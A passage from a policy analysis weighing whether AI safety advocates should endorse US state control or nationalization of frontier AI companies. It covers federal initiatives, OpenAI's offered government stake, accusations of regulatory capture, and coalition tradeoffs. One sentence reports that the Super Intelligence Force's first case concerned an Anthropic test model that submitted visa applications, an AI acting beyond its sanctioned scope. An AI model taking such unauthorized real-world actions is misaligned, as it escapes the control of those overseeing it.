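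On the right, the American Action Forum attacked the Mission as central planning. It is less clear that Steve Bannon objected to it. Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* quoted him alongside news of the launch as saying, "This is corporatism and crony capitalism." But Bannon was attacking Trump's approach to AI in general, and he feared that Trump would stop states from regulating AI. He might well extend the charge to a programme in which AI companies supply the models and computing, but the quotation doesn't show that he had.

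The signed Genesis order contains nothing about state AI laws. The story that a leaked draft would have overridden those laws, and that the White House removed the language before Trump signed, probably comes from confusing two documents. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025) says that the industry was preparing for an order limiting state regulation when Trump issued the Genesis order instead. The order against state laws followed in December. There seems to be no public evidence that the two were ever parts of one draft.

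### The White House accord

Trump signed the one-page accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The companies' internal controls are meant to detect dangers such as hacking or assistance with biological weapons, during training and use. An internal team and the outside auditor would each check the controls and report to the board committee. The accord creates no government auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so each company could choose a lenient auditor.

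The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a signatory that publicly and falsely claimed to have an auditor. Nobody appears to have tested that idea.

On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

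Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called the accord a significant positive step. Basu (2026) was less impressed and summed up its terms in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord may be more useful to advocates as a precedent than as a safeguard. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that has agreed to an outside audit will find it harder to tell Congress that mandatory audits are unworkable. A law requiring audits would be ordinary regulation, so advocates could campaign for it without backing state control.

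### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee that has no laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. Under its charter, it is also to look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

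Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so the 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

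The Force seems to have no legal power of its own to punish a company that ignores the warning. But its leaders' agencies do have powers, and the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic that year, so a company might comply with a request it could lawfully refuse.

Reactions to the Force have mostly been suggestions about what it should do. A Council on Foreign Relations expert's priorities for it include the security of open-weight models and dialogue with China, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Daws adds that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force also plans to consult public interest groups and religious organisations. This could give safety groups a chance to contribute.

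Working with the Force could put safety advocates at odds with defenders of state authority. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the new task force will absorb the work of an AI task force announced in January. That earlier group is apparently the one the December 2025 order created to challenge state AI laws. A safety group that praised the whole federal effort could therefore be endorsing lawsuits against state laws it had helped to pass.

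### What the comparison supports

| Initiative | Legal basis | Power over frontier developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Executive order and existing law | None, except terms for partners and users | 297 projects; 2027 budget unsettled |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises | None directly | First deadline on 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential task force | None of its own; its leaders' agencies have some | Report due in February 2027 |

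Federal science funding probably attracts wide support in part because it takes nothing from private owners. A company that joins Genesis keeps its shares, its models and its right to leave, and scientists who get used to its models may become customers. Support may also come from legislators who hope for money for their home states. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that the first round drew proposals from all 50 states. Another possible explanation is that many voters have never heard of the programme. No poll or experiment seems to show how much each explanation matters.

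If the first explanation is right, the Mission's popularity gives little reason to expect support for nationalization, which would remove the feature that made Genesis acceptable. It is somewhat better evidence about support for a federal AGI project that ran alongside private companies and didn't take their property. But that project would compete with the companies for engineers and chips, while Genesis mostly gives them new partners.

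Backing the Genesis Mission would not legally commit anyone to later state control, since the order gives the government no new authority over developers. Whether it would commit them politically is harder to judge. The Mission's computing power and expert staff would make a later takeover more practical, and a critic could describe support for it as a first step. Events in the Mission's first year suggest otherwise. In 2026 the government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, blacklisted it under procurement laws, put export controls on two of its models and discussed taking shares in OpenAI. None of these actions relied on the Mission, and opposition to it from a safety group would not have prevented them.

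The Mission has only a one-year record and could change. Advocates would have reason to reconsider if the Department of Energy began training general-purpose frontier models, or if companies had to join the Mission to get chips or permits. Until then, they can support particular parts of it, such as biosafety rules and access for outside researchers, and say publicly that this support does not extend to an AGI project.

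The Force is more likely than Genesis to lead to state control, because its February report will recommend a federal role and its leaders already run agencies with power over companies. Advocates who endorse the Force before reading that report would take a larger risk than those who endorse a budget for fusion research.

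## Would advocates look statist or captured?

If AI safety advocates support state control, opponents could also accuse them of wanting state power for its own sake, or of serving AI companies, the security establishment or a political party. Critics already make some of these accusations against groups that have never endorsed state control, so an endorsement would mostly give them better evidence.

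| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates want state power for its own sake | They prefer government command even where a narrower rule would reduce the danger as much | They ask for expiry dates and court review, and want limits on the government's own AI |
| They serve AI companies | Their proposals protect companies their donors have invested in | They back rules that cost those companies money |
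| They serve the security establishment | They accept secrecy and military access without independent checks | They object when agencies demand models without safeguards |
| They serve a party | They judge the same power differently depending on who is president | They apply one standard to both parties |

The table lists behaviour because nobody can observe motives directly. Funding is weaker evidence than behaviour, since donors often give to groups that already agree with them.

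State control can benefit a company that gets to choose the terms. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 50 percent levy would cost its shareholders about $426 billion, while a 5 percent stake would cost them about $43 billion. Advocates will look more statist if they support the levy and friendlier to the industry if they support the small stake.

### OpenAI's offer of a stake

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders's bill. In April 2026 the company published a policy paper on a public wealth fund that would pool shares donated by AI companies and pass the gains to citizens (The Next Web, 2026). The proposed size of the government's stake, 5 percent, became public in early July. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) values that stake at about $42.6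 billion and reports that Altman wanted other leading developers to give up stakes of the same size. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

The stake would be worth little to each citizen. $42.6 billion divided among roughly 340 million Americans is about $125 each, and a fund that paid out 5 percent of that annually would give each person about $6 a year.

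A government stake could be worth much more to OpenAI. When the offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake would give the government a vested interest in those decisions. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to gain favour than a way to benefit the public. Kalash, who supports small public stakes, also expects them to give companies political cover.

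None of this shows that Altman is insincere. He says a financial interest in the company is the best way for the public to share in AI's gains. Anthropic has supported a related idea, investment accounts that give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. But an advocate who endorsed OpenAI's offer on safety grounds would have to explain how a shareholder without voting rights would make any model safer.

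Answering questions on X around the end of February 2026, Altman also wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot. He thought nationalization unlikely on the current trajectory but wanted a close partnership between governments and developers. At the time he was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

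Altman's statements are weak evidence that OpenAI wants a takeover, since he has offered the government 5 percent of the company but not control of it. They are still awkward for advocates who back state control out of concern for safety, because an opponent could quote him and ask why they agree with the head of a company they say needs restraining.

### Bailouts and protection from competitors

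People suspected OpenAI of wanting a bailout well before they heard about the 5 percent. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that the US government could help attract investment by guaranteeing loans. Altman then clarified that it might make sense for governments to build and own their own AI infrastructure and keep the gains, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Friar later denied seeking a bailout.

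The criticism came from both left and right. In January 2026, Elizabeth Warren asked Altman when OpenAI would seek taxpayers' help, and accused the company of "privatizing profits" while seeking ways to make the public pay for failure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026). In June, The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) predicted that once the public held shares, officials would justify every subsidy as a way to protect those shares. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, wants policymakers to prepare to refuse bailout requests (Sherer, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*).

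A gift of shares isn't a bailout, because the company gets no public money, but it could lead to one later. Suppose OpenAI gives 5 percent to a public fund, runs short of cash two years later and asks for a loan guarantee. The guarantee might cost far more than the shares are worth, but officials who had promised families a share of AI's profits would not want to tell them that the shares were now worthless. Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so it could plausibly need the money.

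Full nationalization raises a similar problem. Even the August essay on Schneier on Security, which opposes a generous payout to investors, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "too valuable to let die". Lenders who believed the companies were too valuable to let die might finance risky spending they would otherwise refuse. Congress could reduce this problem by deciding in advance that shareholders would get nothing and lenders would take losses.

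Public stakes could also protect the largest companies from competition, as free-market think tanks warn. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg argues in *Government AI is a terrible idea* that big firms already shape rules in their own favour, and that part-ownership by the government would make it even easier for them to block smaller ones.

Safety advocates are unusually exposed to this argument because they also want rules that small companies may struggle to afford. An advocate who supported both licensing and public stakes would be asking the government to decide who may compete with companies it partly owns. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes against their critics and stresses the civic benefits. Even with those benefits, answering the objection about licensing would require someone independent of the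 fund to issue the licences.

### Accusations since 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media). David Sacks, then at the White House, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

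Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties applied to Anthropic but to almost no startups. Anthropic might still expect to comply more cheaply than its large competitors, so the law weakens Sacks's charge without disproving it.

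In November Sacks turned to advocacy groups, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by a few billionaires. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had also questioned the motives of some safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate them. OpenAI had subpoenaed several non-profit critics during litigation over its restructuring.

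By 2026, political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were saying safety groups promote regulation that would favour Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports.

### What the funding shows

Two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has granted several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety. So critics are right that some safety groups depend on people who invested in a company those groups want to regulate. Pirate Wires expects people with new AI fortunes to give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which could increase this dependence.

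The Future of Life Institute fits the accusation less well. Most of its money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, though Tallinn is one of the institute's founders.

Shared donors don't prove that anyone gives the groups orders, and some of the groups' actions are hard to explain if they work for Anthropic. For example, the Center for AI Safety issued a statement against Anthropic just before the company's stock market launch, a very bad time for early investors.

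Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that helping AI labs is not why advocates raise the alarm. But he saw a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt those companies too much. His concern fits the evidence better than Sacks's accusation. It is also harder to refute, because a group leaves no record of the proposals it chose not to make.

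Critics have said less about ties to the security establishment. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Washington. Current and former fellows have since worked at the Department of Defense and on congressional committees. This shows only that the movement has access to security officials. The accusation of capture would be much more plausible if a group endorsed a secret federal AGI project and then said nothing when the Pentagon punished a developer for keeping its safeguards.

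Some on the right already accuse AI safety advocates of being partisan. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, traces the funding of a journalism fellowship to Open Philanthropy and "a left-wing tech billionaire". Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute defends the movement by listing Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders as people fighting for the same thing. That is a good defence of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which those four endorsed, but it would not help a group whose main bill had only Democratic sponsors.

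### Do political positions damage experts' credibility?

No experiment appears to have tested how people react when AI safety advocates endorse state control. The closest research concerns scientists and scientific journals.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers, Vraga and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. His credibility was high in five of the six, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell significantly only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the versions significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

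Each of the six versions had only about 206 readers. In a simple comparison between two groups of that size, researchers would miss a fairly small drop, a fifth of a standard deviation, about half the time. The experiment therefore makes a large general penalty for advocacy unlikely, but it could have missed a small one.

Zhang (2023) found much more damage in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. In an experiment with 4,260 participants, Trump supporters who learned that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 trusted it much less, and their requests for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, if at all, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

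In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked about 3,700 Americans to rate invented academics with different political views. Respondents found the politically neutral ones most credible. The others lost more credibility as their political statements became stronger, and the loss was largest among respondents with opposing views.

These results differ partly because the endorsements differ. Someone can disagree with a scientist about power plants without seeing him as an opponent, but Trump's supporters could see from Nature's endorsement of Biden that the journal was against them. Kotcher and colleagues' main result also averages over everyone, while Zhang looked at each candidate's supporters separately, so he could detect a loss confined to one side. Nature is also a real institution that many people expect to be neutral, whereas Kotcher and colleagues used a fictional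 scientist on social media.

An endorsement of nationalization would fall somewhere between these cases. It is a policy, but a specific and disputed one, and it would look partisan if the only bill available were Sanders's. The experiments suggest that advocates would lose little credibility on average and more among Republicans. (Any solution aversion would be a further cost.)

Campaign groups may suffer less than Nature did, since people already know they want something. The damage would probably be greater for a technical expert whose testimony persuades legislators because she seems impartial. She could avoid some of it by leaving endorsements to campaigners, though the public may not distinguish her from them if they work for the same organisation.

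### What would reduce suspicion

Advocates can start by disclosing their funding, including any stakes their donors hold in AI companies. Disclosure won't stop the accusations and may supply material for them, but it lets legislators check whether they are true. A donor could also give the shares to charity. He would no longer profit from a higher share price, but the charity would have more to spend, so part of the conflict would remain.

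Grants from the OpenAI Foundation may not be worth taking. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that non-profit leaders doubt the independence of the foundation, whose roughly $130 billion valuation comes largely from its 26 percent stake in OpenAI's business. The foundation has begun making grants, including a round of $40.5 million. A group that accepted a grant and later praised OpenAI's equity offer would look bought, even if the grant had not affected its opinion.

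Taking a position that hurts a funder is better evidence of independence than disclosing the funding, because a captured group would avoid such a position. In the debate over public stakes, an advocate could insist on terms the companies would dislike, such as a ban on rescuing them and a regulator with no connection to the fund. But a group whose donors own Anthropic shares proves little by attacking OpenAI. The four groups that sued in November avoided this problem by suing Anthropic and its main competitors together.

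To answer the charge of partisanship, advocates have to treat presidents of both parties consistently. An advocate who supported Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect test results, but opposed Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic, could look like a Democrat. The two cases differ because Biden's reporting requirements left companies free to keep their safeguards. But that explanation will be more convincing if the advocate has already published a general rule, for example that a president may demand test results but may not order a company to remove a safeguard. The advocate would then have to hold the next Democratic president to that rule.

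## Can the gains outweigh the costs, and does the form of support matter?

A safety group that endorsed state control would probably lose some help from civil-liberties groups, open-source researchers and conservatives. The endorsement could still be worthwhile if other people joined the coalition, or if state control reduced the danger enough to make up for the lost help. Much would depend on the wording and timing of the group's support.

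### The case for paying the costs

Safety groups would lose little help if free-market think tanks stopped supporting them, and unions and economic populists might replace some of the allies who left. On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and both demanded curbs on the AI industry. But NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports little sign that they agreed on how to regulate it. Bannon wanted to send all Chinese nationals in the labs back to China. In June, Trump had said the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart", as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*. One short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force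 for good?*, urges advocates to accept the "ideological discomfort" of such alliances.

Advocates who back state control early might also influence its terms. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the AI labs, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, someone will write the law whether or not safety groups take part.

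The best argument for backing state control is that it might work better than the alternatives. To use invented figures, suppose a testing law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%, and state control would cut it by 40%. If a group's endorsement makes state control 1 percentage point more likely to become law, it lowers the expected risk by 0.01 × 40%, or 0.4%. If the endorsement also hurts the testing law, each percentage point off that law's chances raises the expected risk by 0.01 × 5%, or 0.05%. The endorsement does more good than harm as long as the testing law loses fewer than 8 points.

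This result depends heavily on the assumption that state control would cut the risk by 40%. If it cut the risk by only 10%, the testing law could lose just 2 points before the endorsement did net harm. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing AI development would be bad on balance. If that is right, no coalition would justify it.

State control also has to be a better option than a ban on superintelligence, which could stop the most dangerous work without public ownership and already has unusually broad support. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and Prince Harry signed a call for a prohibition in October 2025. In polling released with it, 30% of American adults said developers should never build superhuman AI, and another 34% said developers should build it only after confirming that it can be made safe and controlled, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's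 AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

### What unions and progressives want

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, has not endorsed public ownership of AI companies. After its convention in June 2026, its president, Liz Shuler, told Mueller of Semafor that companies ceding equity to the government was "not something that has necessarily been our vision". She said the federation had taken no position when Trump tried this in other industries, and that his schemes never seemed to benefit working people. Mueller had asked about Trump's idea, so Shuler might think better of Sanders's commission, which would include a seat for labour. But when Sanders introduced his bill later that month, his office's press release listed no union supporters.

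Unions share some of the safety movement's alarm. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that in April Shuler joined Sanders and called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". The remedies unions propose are mostly regulation and union bargaining power. The AFL-CIO's convention resolution *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026) also calls for action against companies that train AI on copyrighted work without consent. Its members would object to a federal project that did the same.

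Union leaders rejected a moratorium on data centres, partly because the building trades want the construction jobs, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Building unions might therefore support a large federal project for reasons unrelated to safety, and might later resist slowing it down.

The United Electrical Workers (UE), a small union outside the AFL-CIO, has gone further. Its statement *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit* (29 May 2026) called for "public and worker control" of AI and an end to its use for mass surveillance and weapons. UE would presumably oppose a federal AGI project that worked for the Pentagon. In its resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the American Federation of Teachers objects to a few individuals and corporations accumulating wealth and power, but that concern could lead to antitrust cases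 as easily as to public ownership.

Progressive writers are divided. In July the socialist magazine Jacobin published several articles on Sanders's plan. Dustin Guastella supported it in *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for taking more than half the stock. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) called for a movement against AI itself, arguing that employers use it to cheapen labour and that public ownership wouldn't change this. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warned that nationalization alone would deepen AI's worst harms under the current administration.

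Economists and policy writers disagree too. Wilkins and Tucker argue in The Nation (2026) that shareholder votes and board seats would let public officials steer companies. The economist Dean Baker expects a public fund to end up holding overvalued shares. He prefers higher corporate taxes, stricter antitrust enforcement and shorter working weeks, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Makes Clear That He and Trump Have Different Ideas* (2026). Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued on Schneier on Security in June for publicly run AI models instead of shares in the companies.

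So an endorsement would win some progressives and irritate others, and the earlier invented calculation was probably too generous in assuming it would raise the chance of progressives' help by 20 percentage points. Unions and safety groups have also already worked together without anyone having to endorse public ownership. The AFL-CIO, the teachers' union and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a statement, posted on the Economic Policy Institute's website, asking Congress to make federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling".

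Advocates who ally with the populist right can also lose support on the left. After the September assembly, the World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders, Shuler and Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union for sharing a platform with Bannon. The site probably has little influence over unions, but larger groups could make the same complaint about a joint campaign.

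### The case for caution

A group that endorses state control can't easily become neutral again, because opponents will keep quoting the endorsement. Unless Congress decides the matter first, a group therefore gains something by staying neutral for now, since it can still endorse state control later.

Advocates also can't be sure that the government would keep to the purpose they had supported. Wilkins and Tucker describe how the Biden administration gave the chipmaker Intel a grant and Trump's Commerce Department, in retiring it, demanded a tenth of the company. The grant's supporters had not backed a government shareholding. A public AI laboratory that Congress founded for safety research could change just as much under a new president. Common Dreams reports that even Sanders said in June that he had no great confidence in Trump to do the right thing with AI stakes.

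A policy with little political support may not last beyond the next election. According to Wilkins and Tucker, the Trump administration arranged shareholdings in more than two dozen companies with almost no support from traditional Republicans. Two prominent critics of Trump, Adam Kinzinger and Joe Scarborough, have already called for privatizing the stakes. They can't do that themselves, but a later administration could sell the shares if few people in Congress wanted to keep them.

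Supporters could reply that households would defend a public fund once it paid each of them a dividend. The government's existing shareholdings have no such defenders, because the income has no specified use, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes. The reply is plausible, but households would be defending the dividend, and a president could keep paying it while giving up the shareholder votes that might stop a dangerous model.

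### Would one group's radicalism help the others?

Some advocates might hope that one organisation's demand for nationalization would make another's testing bill look moderate. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a more extreme group in a movement changes support for a moderate one. The effect can increase or reduce that support.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this effect in two online experiments. Each participant read about two groups in turn. The first had either a radical or a moderate agenda and either radical or peaceful tactics, which made four versions. The second was always the same moderate group.

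The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. The group in that experiment wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked meat producers' offices and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The group in that one wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one, and its radical members damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

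Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Participants found the moderates less radical by comparison and identified with them more. This happened among Republicans as well as Democrats. But a radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the climate experiment, it changed average support by about half a point out of 100.

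An organisation that calls for nationalization in reports and congressional testimony has a radical agenda but ordinary tactics. These results suggest that it would do almost nothing to help more moderate safety groups and could damage itself. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 4.46 with a moderate agenda and 2.53 with a radical one. The loss of support might be smaller for AI, since about two thirds of adults in the Verasight survey supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to the public.

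Results from other experiments are more mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, covers a British campaign for sustainable catering at a university (485 participants) and an American anti-fracking campaign (455 participants). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British case and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. All this research is about protest, which is quite different from endorsing a policy.

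Simpson and colleagues expect the positive effect to shrink, and possibly turn negative, if opponents convince the public that the radicals and moderates are one group. They also think their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups in quick succession. With a longer gap, people might carry their dislike of the radicals over to the moderates. Both conditions are likely in AI politics, where critics already describe the safety groups as a single network with shared donors, and news about different groups arrives weeks or months apart.

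### Five public positions compared

The table gives estimates of how each group of allies would respond to five positions, compared with the present, when most safety groups say nothing about ownership. Entries marked E rest on evidence of what people in that group have said about similar proposals or done alongside safety groups. Entries marked I are inferences. Even the evidence for the E entries is indirect, since no major safety group has yet endorsed state control.

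| Position | Free-market groups | Civil-liberties groups | Open-source advocates | Security hawks | Unions and progressives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional endorsement | Small loss (E) | Large loss (I) | Loss (I) | Divided (E) | Divided (E) |
| Support with published conditions | Small loss (E) | Small loss (I) | Depends on openness (I) | Little change (I) | Small gain (I) |
| Neutrality | No change (I) | Still allies on state laws (E) | No change (I) | Still allies on chips (E) | Still allies on regulation (E) |
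| Opposition | Small gain (I) | Small gain (I) | Small gain (I) | Little change (I) | Small loss (I) |
| Division of labour | Small loss (I) | Small loss (I) | Small loss (I) | Little change (I) | Small gain (I) |

Advocates who endorse state control of AI unconditionally lose bargaining power as well as allies, because a senator has no reason to add a safeguard in return for support she already has.

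Advocates could keep some allies by attaching conditions to their support for state control. Requiring warrants might reassure the ACLU, and giving workers a formal role might interest unions. Some conditions would gain one ally at the expense of another. A promise to publish models, for example, would please researchers but worry hawks. No condition would satisfy the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which objects even to small government ownership stakes.

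The wording of a group's position matters too. A group can say that it supports a bill if it contains certain protections, or that it opposes the bill until it does. The demands are the same, but the first wording could lead to headlines saying that the group supports nationalization. If Congress later drops the protections, a group that said "oppose until" has no endorsement to withdraw. Conditions also need to be few and well known, because people who hear only that a group backs state control will imagine the details for themselves, as Cohen's liberal students did with job training.

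A group could stay neutral on who should own frontier developers and still call for public laboratories to face the same tests and outside auditors as private ones. Neutrality would become harder to maintain if an ownership bill came to a vote, and the group might lose members who wanted it to take a side.

Opposing state control outright would please free-market groups, but they would probably still fight the next testing bill. It would also strain relations with Sanders, the main Senate sponsor of the superintelligence ban, and would be awkward to reverse after an accident.

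Advocates could divide the work, with one organisation campaigning for state control while the others keep out of it. The movement already does this loosely. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI has proposed an international AGI project, while Americans for Responsible Innovation works on chip exports and testing. The flank experiments suggest that moderates would gain little from this, so the main benefit would be to confine the damage to one organisation.

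To get that benefit, the organisations would need separate leaders and preferably separate donors. Simpson and colleagues think moderates may do better if they openly distance themselves from the radicals. But the disagreement has to be genuine, because a leaked email showing that the groups had staged it would give opponents proof that they were one organisation.

### A normal year and an emergency

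In ordinary politics, an endorsement would alienate allies immediately, while an ownership law would have little chance in Congress before 2029. A serious AI accident could change that quickly. Suppose that, in the invented example above, a group's endorsement after an accident made state control 10 percentage points more likely instead of 1. The endorsement would then be worth 4%. The accident would also make a testing law easier to pass, so the group would have more to lose. But even if that law's chance of passing rose to 80%, the endorsement would have to reduce it to zero to cancel the gain.

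A law written in an emergency might also work less well than one Congress had debated for a year, which would lower the 40%. The kind of accident matters too. If a company's model caused it, people would probably blame the company and want the government to step in, but safety advocates would have a hard time arguing for more government control after an accident caused by a military system.

Alarm without a disaster may not be enough to get Congress to act. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown, but Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate in "some sort of emergency session", NPR reports.

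A financial crash would create another opening. Guastella notes that AI stocks make up roughly a third of the stock market, and he argues that if taxpayers bail out the industry, they should own it. Populists of both parties might agree. But a crash that strengthened the case for public ownership could also weaken the safety case, because people who had just watched AI companies fail might find it harder to believe that those companies' products were dangerous.

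A group could prepare for either event by publishing its conditions in advance and endorsing nothing until the event happens. After an accident, it could respond within days, and opponents would find it harder to say that it had invented the plan to exploit a tragedy. Civil-liberties groups would still remember the secret surveillance that followed the September 11 attacks. To keep them as allies, the group would probably have to insist that any emergency powers expire on a fixed date unless Congress votes to renew them.
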